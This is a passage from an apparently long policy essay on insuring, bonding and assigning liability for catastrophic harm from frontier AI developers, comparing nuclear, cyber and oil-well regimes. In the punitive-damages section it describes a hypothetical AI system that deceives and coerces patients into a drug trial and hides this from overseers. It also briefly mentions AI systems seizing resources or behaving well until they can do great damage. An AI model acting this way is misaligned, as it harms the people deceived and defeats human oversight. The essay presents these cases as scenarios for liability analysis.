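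The money comes in two layers. The first is $500 million of private insurance for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, which treats that sum as a limit for the site's whole lifetime, not for each accident. If claims go higher, operators across the country owe "retrospective premiums", which fall due only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts these at up to $158.0 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15.0 billion in all. A 5% surcharge can raise the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so the full sum could take over six years to arrive. If the money runs out, Congress must decide whether victims need further relief, according to the NRC.

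Even $16.3 billion is only about a ninth of Japan's estimate of the full cost of Fukushima.

The shared layer barely punishes carelessness directly. An operator whose reactor melts down loses its plant, but it pays the same retrospective premium as the owner of a reactor across the country, about 1% of the layer. The main effect is on the other operators, since each stands to lose up to $165.9 million per reactor from an accident at a plant it does not run.

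Nuclear companies do watch one another. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, requires members to join the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes how the institute once got a company's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the federal regulator.

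Insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. According to Trout, by the 1970s they expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report put the rate at one in every 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right. Serious incidents have since become more than ten times rarer. It is hard to know how much of that improvement insurers caused, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the same plants.

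### From reactors to AI models

Trout's 2024 proposal applies the nuclear liability rules to "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap set by law, and would have to hold insurance. Victims could sue no other company, so insurers would not have to pay for the same event through several customers.

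A legal cap on liability is a smaller concession to developers than it appears, because a company already cannot pay more than it owns. Trout would set the cap well above that amount. Without a cap, premiums could be prohibitive, and Trout doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. If the hypothetical developer had insurance for the full $200 billion, priced at the expected loss, its precaution would save it $1 billion a year in premiums, so it would buy the precaution.

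The argument for that figure has weakened since 2024. A developer worth $1.5 trillion might now be able to pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a $200 billion cap would protect its shareholders from most of the bill. Halving the risk would be worth $1 billion a year to them instead of $5 billion, so they would still want the $0.5 billion precaution but not an equally effective one that cost $2 billion.

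Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a similar scheme, which combines compulsory private insurance with a shared industry pool and federal support for losses beyond the pool's capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear operators, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

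CSIS sees limits to the comparison. A nuclear accident happens at one known site, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, so an AI law would have to define carefully which event triggers payment. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers shared a layer of $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, about 19 times what the owner of one reactor owes. Each would therefore have a much stronger reason to watch the others.

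### What insurers will sell

No insurer appears to offer a frontier developer anything close to $20 billion of cover. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Cover of $300 million would raise the value of the hypothetical developer's precaution by $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the precaution's cost.

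Companies that use AI are losing cover as well. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurance groups filed in 2026 to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because of an unfounded accusation. Specialist insurers sell policies for AI failures, but these pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

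Insurers normally rely on claims arriving separately, so that premiums from many customers pay for the few that have accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also know much less about a model than its developer does. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to some of them.

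CSIS worries that the lack of insurance will slow the adoption of AI. The lack of insurance is less clearly bad for deterrence, since a rich developer without it has to pay for its own accidents. It hurts victims and small customers more, particularly where a developer's contracts limit its liability to the fees the customer has paid.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI being uninsurable would prove exaggerated. Insurance policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop. Trout and colleagues think businesses that use AI agents could have policies paying billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and safety standards. But they expect developers will need purpose-built institutions for catastrophes caused by frontier models.

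The government could start by requiring insurers to price severe AI risks, as *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes. Federal law has for years required them to do the same for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The exercise might show how much cover a mandate could reasonably require, though it would not create any cover itself.

### A narrow mandate and a mutual

If the law simply required $20 billion of cover now, a rich developer would probably create a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its own parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives. Unless it buys further cover from outside insurers, a captive adds nothing to the wealth at stake, because it only moves the parent's money into another account. It also has little power to refuse its owner. Smaller developers that couldn't afford a captive might have to close.

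Trout therefore favours what the 2025 article calls a narrow, deep and restrictive mandate. It would apply to a few major developers and to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and it would forbid pure captives. It would not cover routine accidents, because customers and courts already press developers to avoid them. Trout hopes the mandate would lead to a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

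In the 2026 article, Trout proposes first encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer voluntarily. Each would pay premiums based on its risk and the scale of its activity, and none would control the board. Insurers are already exempt from much of US federal competition law, although the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a rival. If developers refused, the government could make insurance compulsory and push insurers into a joint pool to provide it. Trout expects this would lead to higher premiums and more hostile relations.

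Trout, Kvist and Dattani took up the idea again in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026). Their mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. They argue that lawsuits are a poor substitute because most end in a settlement drafted by lawyers rather than an expert investigation of what went wrong.

All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and maintains a safety standard that its customers must meet. AIUC could gain from greater demand for AI insurance and audits. Before joining the company, Trout did the research for the 2025 article with funding from other organisations.

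A mutual has a motive that a commercial insurer lacks, but its members can still reject a precaution. Suppose five developers, all like the hypothetical one, each promise $5 billion towards a catastrophe that any other member causes. They then vote on requiring every member to take the $0.5 billion precaution. For each member, the rule is worth $0.25 billion a year in protection for its own assets, plus $0.1 billion because four other companies become half as likely to trigger a $5 billion payment. The total is $0.35 billion, the same as with a commercial policy and less than the $0.5 billion precaution, so the members would vote against the rule.

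But a catastrophe at one developer would probably hurt the rest, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt the whole nuclear industry. If each member would lose $10 billion in value when another caused a catastrophe, the rule would be worth another $0.2 billion to each member, for a total of $0.55 billion each. All five would then vote for a precaution that none would take alone. A mutual could inspect its members to make sure they complied.

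The same interdependence could leave the mutual without money. A catastrophe that frightened customers away from every AI company would make members less able to pay what they had promised just when it fell due. Nuclear operators face less of this risk because people keep buying electricity after an accident. Developers could instead deposit the money in advance, though this would cost them more. Members would also remain competitors, and the largest might vote for standards that burden small rivals more than they reduce danger.

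### The record of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity, doubt that liability insurers will make AI developers safer. They point to insurance against hacking and data breaches, a niche product in the late 1990s that became a market worth billions of dollars a year. According to CSIS, their 2025 study found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

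Insurers also sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. After a breach, the lawyers they supplied could stop outside investigators from sharing findings with the hacked company, because a written account of its mistakes might help someone suing it. A liability insurer profits when its customer avoids paying damages, whether by preventing the harm or by winning the lawsuit.

Trout accepts much of this criticism. Strict liability and laws requiring companies to disclose incidents would both reduce the problem with lawyers. Under strict liability, companies would have less reason to hide carelessness because they would be liable either way. Trout adds that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they have largely agreed on basic requirements such as a second login step. Insurers could test AI models in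 a similar way, by having experts attack them.

Both sides may be right about different kinds of mandate. A broad mandate that let many insurers compete for developers' business could easily repeat the early history of cyber insurance, because the insurer with the fewest demands would attract the most customers. A mutual or a single pool would not face that competition, and Trout reports that even the sceptics think they can work. Cyber insurers have also had thousands of breaches to learn from, whereas an AI insurer that misjudged the risk of a catastrophe might collect premiums for decades before anyone noticed the mistake.

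CSIS instead concludes that cyber insurers failed because they could not check what their customers were doing. It wants governments to license independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS report. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that these verifiers would lose nothing if they were wrong, whereas an insurer would have to pay. That is a good reason to involve insurers, but how good depends on the size of the policy. An insurer with $50 million at stake in a $1 trillion catastrophe would bear 0.005% of the loss.

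### Can a developer insure against fines?

Fines could stop deterring a developer if an insurer paid them. Under a 7% ceiling, the hypothetical developer complies because it expects a breach to cost it $0.7 billion in fines. If an insurer covered the fines for a fixed premium, complying would no longer save the developer that money. An insurer that could observe the breach would charge $0.7 billion more, which would preserve the incentive to comply. But the insurer would then be knowingly covering an offence that the regulator was unaware of.

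Courts in many countries refuse to enforce insurance against fines for serious or deliberate wrongdoing, because a payout would defeat the purpose of the punishment. The rules vary by country and by type of fine, and policies often promise to pay fines only where the law allows it. The AI Act's articles on fines do not mention insurance, so national law would probably determine whether companies can insure against those fines.

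Insurers already sell cover for violations of AI regulations. Since October 2024, AXA XL has offered an addition to its cyber policies that covers violations of the AI Act by companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. CSIS reports that Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, includes regulatory violations in policies worth up to $25 million. Depending on the wording and the local law, such a policy might pay the fine itself or only the cost of lawyers and investigations.

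A $25 million policy would make little difference to the hypothetical developer, whose maximum fine is $1.2 billion. But if the law allowed insurance to cover fines, the same policy could cover the entire €15 million maximum for a laboratory with little revenue.

The usual case for compulsory insurance does not extend to fines, because fines go to the state, not to victims. A mutual that paid its members' fines would be especially harmful. If five members split a $1.2 billion fine equally, the offender would pay $240 million. With a 25% chance of detection, it would expect to lose only $60 million for a breach that saved it $500 million. Legislators could bar all insurers, including mutuals, from paying breach-based penalties but still let them cover a developer's legal fees for contesting one.

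## Would bonds or minimum capital help?

A regulator can make a developer's owners risk more of their own money without needing an insurer willing to cover a catastrophe. It can require the developer to keep its net assets above a minimum, or to post a bond, which is money or a guarantee that the developer provides in advance and forfeits if harm or a breach occurs. In the running example, such a rule would be worthwhile if tying up the money cost less than 9% a year. Oil producers in Texas did less damage after the state tightened its bond rules, but the required bonds now cover only a small part of the clean-up costs.

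### Whose money is at risk

With a cash bond, the developer gives money or safe securities to the state or a trustee and gets them back when it ends the risky activity. Until then, the developer cannot pay them out as dividends, and its other creditors cannot claim them. In the earlier example, a bankrupt company's victims had to share $200 billion in cash with its suppliers and received 31 cents per dollar owed. If $100 billion of that cash had been in a bond reserved for the victims, they would have received about 59 cents.

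A cash bond increases what shareholders can lose only if they supply new money for it, so the developer would have to sell new shares. If the hypothetical developer posted the $50 billion it already has as a bond, it would still have only $50 billion to lose. If it borrowed another $50 billion for the bond, its lenders, not its shareholders, would lose that money in a catastrophe.

Under a third-party guarantee, a bank or specialist insurer, known as a surety, promises to pay if the company does not. The insurance broker Higginbotham explains that the surety can then recover the money from the company. Unlike insurance, a guarantee therefore leaves the loss with the company if it is solvent. The surety loses money only when the company cannot repay it, so it has reason to check the company's finances as well as its conduct. But a surety asked to guarantee $50 billion for a frontier developer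 would face the same uncertainty that deters insurers.

A minimum capital rule, like those for banks, lets a company keep and use its money as long as its assets exceed its debts by the required amount. This costs the company less than a cash bond but protects victims less, because software and brands can lose their value in a disaster and victims must share whatever is left with other creditors. However, the rule would force a failing developer to raise money or stop work long before it was down to its last $2 billion, when it might gamble on a rushed launch.

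A catastrophe bond covers claims with outside investors' money. A separate company holds the money in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly return for taking the risk. If a defined event occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money, and the amount they lose goes towards the claims. Because the investors bear that loss, the developer's incentive to take care has to come from what it pays each year, as with other insurance.

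### The cost of locking money up

The hypothetical developer would buy its $0.5 billion precaution only if it had at least $100 billion at stake, so it needs another $50 billion. Suppose that keeping this money in a bond costs 3% a year, the difference between the return shareholders want and the return the deposit earns. The bond then costs $1.5 billion a year. The precaution prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so the net gain is $4.5 billion after subtracting the cost of the precaution, and $3 billion after also subtracting the cost of the bond.

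| Yearly cost of locked money | Cost of locking up $50 billion | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 3% | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 6% | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 9% | $4.5 billion | None |
| 12% | $6.0 billion | Loss of $1.5 billion |

A developer's own estimate of this cost will probably be higher than the cost to society, because shareholders want compensation for the risk of losing the deposit. Once the developer has taken the precaution, that risk is 0.5% a year, which makes the expected loss $0.25 billion a year. But the money would go to victims, so it isn't a loss to society.

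The true cost depends mostly on what the developer would otherwise do with the money. Investors who know their $50 billion will sit in government bonds have little reason to demand the returns they expect from AI, so a developer that can easily sell shares may face a cost near the top of the table. A developer that can't raise more would have to take the money from its computing budget and might give up very profitable projects. Even Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers several times the cash it holds.

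The bond also has to be roughly the right size. In this example, an extra $40 billion would cost $1.2 billion a year and achieve nothing, because with $90 billion at stake the precaution is worth only $0.45 billion to the developer, which is less than it costs. Real developers choose among many precautions at different prices, so they would still take some of them if the bond were slightly too small. Making the developer hold the full $1 trillion would require setting aside another $950 billion, at a cost of $28.5 billion a year, though the expected harm from its work is only $10 billion a year.

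A bond would also discourage the developer from taking on less valuable projects. With $100 billion at stake, the developer pays $0.5 billion a year for the precaution, $1.5 billion for keeping the money locked up and an expected $0.5 billion in damages. A project must therefore be worth at least $2.5 billion a year to the developer, instead of $0.5 billion. That is still less than half of the project's $5.5 billion yearly cost to society.

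### Whom a minimum would exclude

The standard analysis of minimum assets is Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). In its model, the state can see what people own but not how careful they are or how much they gain from a risky activity. Requiring a minimum level of assets keeps out the people who own the least, who would have taken the least care and been too willing to take part.

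A minimum capital requirement keeps out some people who should have taken part, because their gain would have exceeded the harm they could be expected to cause, even with poor care. The best minimum is therefore always smaller than the harm. If the minimum is set slightly below the harm, the people this admits have almost the right incentives, so their bad decisions cause almost no net loss to society, while the useful activity among them is a clear benefit. Shavell also finds that a minimum is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm from someone who takes no care. For developers like the hypothetical one, that means an average benefit of less than $10 billion a year.

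Suppose a laboratory with $5 billion in assets does research worth $2 billion a year to society, with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so the research is well worth doing. But the laboratory could not meet a $100 billion minimum capital requirement, so the research would end.

The minimum can also impose costs on companies that would have been careful without it. If courts applied an accurate negligence rule, a developer with $75 billion would already buy the precaution. The same minimum would force it to raise another $25 billion, at a cost of $0.75 billion a year, without making it any safer. The same is true of a developer whose managers are cautious by temperament.

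Shavell notes that companies can raise capital, which makes exclusion less of a problem for them than for individuals and justifies a higher minimum capital requirement. But such requirements tend to do more harm than good when a company's victims are its own customers, because customers who know about a danger will pay less for the product. A requirement for AI companies would therefore make the most sense for harm to people who aren't their customers.

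Compulsory insurance excludes fewer people than a minimum capital requirement does. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, however careful people are. Some people would gain 15 from it and should take part, while others would gain only 5 and should not. The minimum must be 50 to keep out the second group, but that also keeps out everyone in the first group who owns less than 50. Insurance costs 10, so it discourages the people who would gain 5 but admits anyone who would gain 15 and can pay the 10.

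A minimum capital requirement can be better than mandatory insurance when insurers cannot see how careful their customers are. Suppose spending 2.49 on care cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. Someone with assets of 50 will spend it, because it reduces their expected loss by 2.50. But if they first have to pay a premium of about 3.70, they have only about 46.30 left to lose. Care then reduces their expected loss by only about 2.32, so they stop taking it. This effect would be very small for the hypothetical developer, since a premium of $0.2 billion would lower the value of its precaution by only $1 million a year.

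These results concern care that makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework the model for care that makes an accident smaller, and find that it can be best to ban anyone who could not pay for the full harm from the activity. The earlier example of an emergency shutdown system may explain why. A developer with $100 billion at stake would have no reason to install a system that still left $200 billion of harm, because an accident would take the full $100 billion either way.

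### Oil producers in Texas

The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas, where oil and gas companies sometimes go bankrupt and leave wells unplugged. These "orphan" wells can leak into groundwater. Texas producers could long pay a yearly fee of 3% of a bond's value instead of posting the bond. According to the Texas Legislature, a 2001 law raised the fee to 12.5% and ended this option from September 2004.

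The new requirement took effect in March 2002 and applied to each producer from its next annual licence renewal. The sums were modest. A producer with up to ten wells had to provide $25,000, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of cover depended on a producer's finances and safety record.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied what happened next by comparing the output of producers that had already posted bonds with the output of those that had not. The comparison was possible because the state assigns each producer's renewal month, so producers could not choose when to comply.

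Many small producers left the industry. About 28% of the smallest fifth closed in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the industry's yearly exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. Output fell by about 5% among the smaller 80% of producers, and most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

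Producers that went out of business had been leaving about 16 orphan wells a month, and afterwards they left about three. Weighted by the size of the producer, orphan wells per lease fell by 65%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout result is the least certain because the records often did not identify the producer.

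According to the American Economic Association, some of the improvement came from better practice and some from the worst small producers leaving. This mostly eases the concern that bonds unfairly exclude small producers, though some of those that left may not have deserved to. The Texas House Research Organization recorded that supporters of a 2003 bill to relax the rules argued that many small producers could not get a bond at a reasonable price. Besides expected losses, sureties have to charge for checks and paperwork, and the costs of these weigh most on small customers.

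The bonds worked even though they were much smaller than the harm. Boomhower roughly estimates that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, while plugging one and cleaning up the site cost the state about $14,000. A $25,000 bond could therefore exceed the cost of plugging and cleanup, at least for a producer with only one well. Abandoned wells are also easy to find, so a producer that abandoned one could expect to lose its bond. By contrast, an AI developer that forfeited its bond only after a catastrophe would have a 99% chance of keeping the bond each year, however careless it was.

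Sureties in Texas could also judge thousands of producers by their records, which they could not do for a handful of frontier developers.

### Bonds that fall behind

The US government also requires bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land. In 2023 it held about $425 million in bonds for 110,000 wells, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026). That was $3,873 a well, or about 5% of the average clean-up cost of $71,000. The minimum bond amounts dated from 1951 and 1960, and nobody had adjusted them for inflation. Officials could have demanded more from risky operators, but they set 82% of bonds at the minimum.

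In 2024 the government raised the minimum bond covering all of an operator's wells in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. The new minimum would cover a typical operator's clean-up costs, but only about a tenth of the average cost per operator, because a few operators with a great many wells raise the average. In June 2026 the Interior Department proposed returning to $25,000. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group that opposes the change, estimates it could expose taxpayers to $6.2 billion in costs.

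Texas has a similar problem. It set its bond amounts in the early 1990s, and they now fall far short of the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug one well, according to Oil & Gas Watch. ProPublica found that the state holds $565 million in bonds, about 1.5% of a projected bill of $37.9 billion. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the cost of dealing with existing orphan wells reached a record $202 million in 2026. The success that Boomhower measured evidently did not solve the problem permanently.

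Owners can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that low-revenue wells are especially likely to move to companies with less revenue, and that wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged. A developer might similarly sell an ageing but still dangerous model to a company with few assets, unless the buyer had to post a bond as large as the seller's.

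Legislators could tie an AI bond to inflation or to a developer's spending on computing, so that it would not become too small if nobody updated it. Lobbying against the bond would be a harder problem. Regulators know from experience what it costs to plug a well and that every well will eventually need plugging, yet the federal bonds covered only a twentieth of the cost. An AI regulator would have to justify a far larger bond for a disaster that had never happened, while developers could show exactly what the locked-up money was costing them.

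### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Few people have made concrete proposals of this kind for AI, and the most detailed concern catastrophe bonds rather than cash bonds or minimum capital requirements. Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds among the instruments that might cover frontier AI, alongside a developers' mutual and government support.

The most complete plan is AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Daniel Reti. AI Frontiers describes Reti as the head of Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk and so might profit from the scheme. Each developer would set up a special company to hold investors' money in safe assets. The yearly payment to investors would include a surcharge that rose or fell with an independent safety score. Reti suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a licence.

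Reti assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that for taking on a poorly understood risk, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. Reti thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

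The high price of a catastrophe bond would make it a surprisingly strong incentive for its size. If investors applied the same mark-up to the hypothetical developer, whose yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the developer would pay them 5% to 7% of the bond's value a year. If they also believed that the precaution halved the risk, taking it would save the developer 2.5% to 3.5% a year. The developer needs to save another $0.25 billion a year before the precaution is worth buying, so it would need a bond of about $7 billion to $10 billion. With the precaution in place, it would pay investors about $0.25 billion a year, compared with $1.5 billion for locking up $50 billion of its own money.

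That is still more cover for one developer than Reti expects for the whole industry. If the developer had a $100 million share of the initial market, the precaution would save it about $3 million a year. Even if the whole $500 million went to victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would cover 0.05% of their losses.

The calculation also depends on the safety score registering the precaution. If the score rewarded publishing policies and passing tests, developers would spend their money on those. Another article in AI Frontiers notes that investors would also have few past losses to judge by. Reti suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. The lack of buyers could just as well mean that investors didn't know how to price the bonds.

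It is also hard to choose what should trigger payment. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as a model acquiring resources on its own above some threshold, would be faster, but the bond might pay out for a harmless incident or fail to pay out after a real catastrophe. If payment depended on losses across the industry, nobody would have to prove whose model was responsible, but careful developers would share the consequences of a rival's carelessness. Reti expects early bonds to combine these methods, for example by setting money aside when a technical failure occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability.

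An AI catastrophe would probably also lower share prices, so investors would lose money on the bond just as their other holdings fell. Investors like hurricane bonds because hurricanes rarely have this effect. Reti suggests that buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They could not protect themselves this way against human extinction, but they would not need to, because having bought the bond would leave them no worse off. The bond's price would therefore not reflect the risk of extinction. Reti argues that the safety measures the bonds encouraged would reduce that risk anyway, which is plausible only where the same precautions work against both extinction and smaller catastrophes.

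A $10 million yearly payment would be trivial for the largest developers, but it would have taken a third of Mistral's 2025 revenue. A compulsory scheme would need to exempt companies whose models could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, or adjust the required cover to how dangerous the model is.

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes something similar for the unpredictable behaviour of present-day AI, and deliberately leaves existential threats aside. Each developer would choose its own trigger, and investors would demand a higher return if an auditor judged the trigger vague or the system risky. But a developer could choose an event so unlikely that investors would accept a low return. The bond would then be cheap because it covered almost nothing, so a regulator that wanted protection against catastrophes would have to set the trigger itself.

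## Who could be made to answer for a loss no company can pay?

Insurance or bonds of any realistic size would leave most of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe uncovered. To charge for the rest, legislators could allow larger damages awards after smaller accidents, make rival developers share the cost, collect a fee for the risk in advance, or hold the people who finance and run the developer liable. The advance fee comes closest to making the developer pay for the whole risk, but only if experts can judge how dangerous its work is.

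### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe may be able to pay for a smaller accident with the same cause. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system given the job of recruiting patients for a trial of a risky drug. When too few people volunteer, it deceives and coerces others into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. The patients fall seriously ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the people who deployed the system could not have been confident that it would be.

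Weil would have the court also award punitive damages for the risk of a larger disaster. Suppose 100 patients each suffered $100,000 of harm, and the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil's summary of the method, gives a formula for each victim's share:

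*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system. *CP* is the victim's compensation, and *CT* is the total payable harm that the developer could expect to cause. *EP* measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the unpayable risk. It equals 1 if halving the danger to the victim also halves the unpayable risk, and 0.2 if halving that danger cuts the unpayable risk by 10%. *EA* is the average of this measure across all payable harms.

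The last term gives more of the punitive damages to the accidents that reveal the most. Suppose a developer's models cause equal amounts of harm by deceiving patients and by giving bad tax advice, and *EP* is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the advice. The average is 0.6, so the deceived patients would receive five-sixths of the punitive damages. The developer would then gain more from preventing deception than from improving the tax advice.

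In the running example, the developer could pay $50 billion of the $1 trillion loss, leaving $950 billion unpaid. At a 1% yearly chance, *N* is $9.5 billion a year. If payable accidents happen in 10% of years, the developer must pay $95 billion in punitive damages for each one to average $9.5 billion a year, and that is nearly twice what it owns. The punitive award is within its $50 billion only if payable accidents happen in at least 19% of years.

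The table shows how this affects the developer's incentive, assuming that ordinary damages are small and that the precaution makes only the catastrophe less likely.

| Share of years with a payable accident | Award needed for each accident | Value of the precaution to the developer | Buys it for $0.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $190 billion | $0.25 billion | No |
| 10% | $95 billion | $0.5 billion | Indifferent |
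| 15% | $63 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| 19% | $50 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

When accidents happen in 19% of years, the precaution is worth as much to the developer as to society. If they happen in 10% of years, the precaution would cut the award from $95 billion to $47.5 billion, but the developer could pay only $50 billion. The precaution therefore saves the developer $2.5 billion per accident, or $0.25 billion a year, plus another $0.25 billion a year because the developer is less likely to lose everything in the catastrophe.

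A smaller award would work better in that case. Weil defines *CT* as expected harm but elsewhere describes it as the harm a system has actually done. On the second reading, each accident leads to an award of $9.5 billion. The drug-trial example also follows this reading, since its $2 billion award is not increased to account for the chance that no accident would have happened. The developer can afford $9.5 billion, so halving *N* saves it $0.475 billion a year, and the precaution is worth about $0.73 billion to it in all. The developer would therefore take the precaution, but it would still pay for only a tenth of the risk it created and might continue projects whose dangers outweigh their benefits.

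### Fewer warnings, same catastrophe

Weil told AXRP that developers might "iron out" the payable accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula guards against this, because when accidents become rarer, *CT* shrinks and the award for each one grows. But this safeguard fails once the award exceeds the developer's assets. Suppose a filter on the model's output cut payable accidents from 20% of years to 10% and did nothing about the catastrophe. The award would double from $47.5 billion to $95 billion, but the developer could pay only $50 billion, so its expected bill would fall from $9.5 billion a year to $5 billion. The developer would therefore spend up to $4.5 billion a year on the filter, nine times what the real precaution costs.

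The result is much better if the same faults cause both small and large disasters. If the developer's precaution also cut the yearly chance of a payable accident from 10% to 5%, it would save $2.75 billion a year, even though the developer could not pay either award in full.

The proposal therefore depends on how AI systems fail. A system with short-term goals may misbehave openly because getting caught does not matter to those goals, and a failed attempt to seize resources would leave victims who could sue. A more capable system might behave well until it could do great damage. Weil thinks the proposal can work if developers expect that an accident they could pay for is very likely to happen before a catastrophe. Weil sees no strong reason to think such warnings are unlikely, but concedes that nobody knows how these smaller accidents and catastrophes are related. The break-ins by AI agents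 in the summer of 2026 suggest that some warnings will come, although victims with small losses have little reason to sue.

American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and constitutional limits make them reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the harm. In the drug-trial example, punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. Weil does not expect judges to accept such awards on their own, partly because they never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's older argument that punitive damages should make up for wrongdoers who escape a lawsuit. A state legislature could remove the malice requirement, but awards that large might still be unconstitutional.

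Trout doubts that juries could estimate these risks consistently, and suspects that developers would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, and that they would know more than a regulator writing rules in advance because they would have seen how a particular system failed. But being right on average isn't enough when some awards exceed what the developer can pay. If half of juries awarded $20 billion and half awarded $80 billion, the average award would be $50 billion, but the hypothetical developer would pay an average of only $35 billion, because it could pay only $50 billion of the larger award.

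The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed giving juries less discretion by tying the award to how many danger signs from a fixed checklist were present. Weil considers that formula arbitrary and notes that many of the signs are matters of degree.

Large awards could also discourage developers from looking for risks in their products. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a company that investigates its products' risks creates evidence that it knew about them, which can expose it to punitive damages. Weil's formula reduces this problem by counting what the developer should have known as well as what it did know. But it is much easier for a court to establish that a developer ignored a test result than that it should have run the test.

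Punitive damages paid before a catastrophe would already have penalized the developer for the risk, even if the catastrophe then destroyed the courts. If the catastrophe came first, the developer would pay nothing. Including extinction in the formula also quickly produces damages larger than anyone's assets. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion, so a jury that found such a chance after one minor accident would bankrupt the hypothetical developer.

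### Making rivals pay

When an American insurance company becomes insolvent, a state guaranty association can call on other insurers to help pay its customers' claims. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025) proposes applying the same principle to frontier developers. If one caused a catastrophe it could not pay for, the others would together owe the rest. Existing law can make one company pay another's share when both contributed to an injury, but Friedman's proposal would make companies pay even if they had no part in the catastrophe.

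Nuclear power offers two partial precedents, the shared layer of insurance for American reactors and the contributions that Japanese utilities made after Fukushima. The American arrangement limits what each operator can owe, while the basic version of Friedman's scheme does not.

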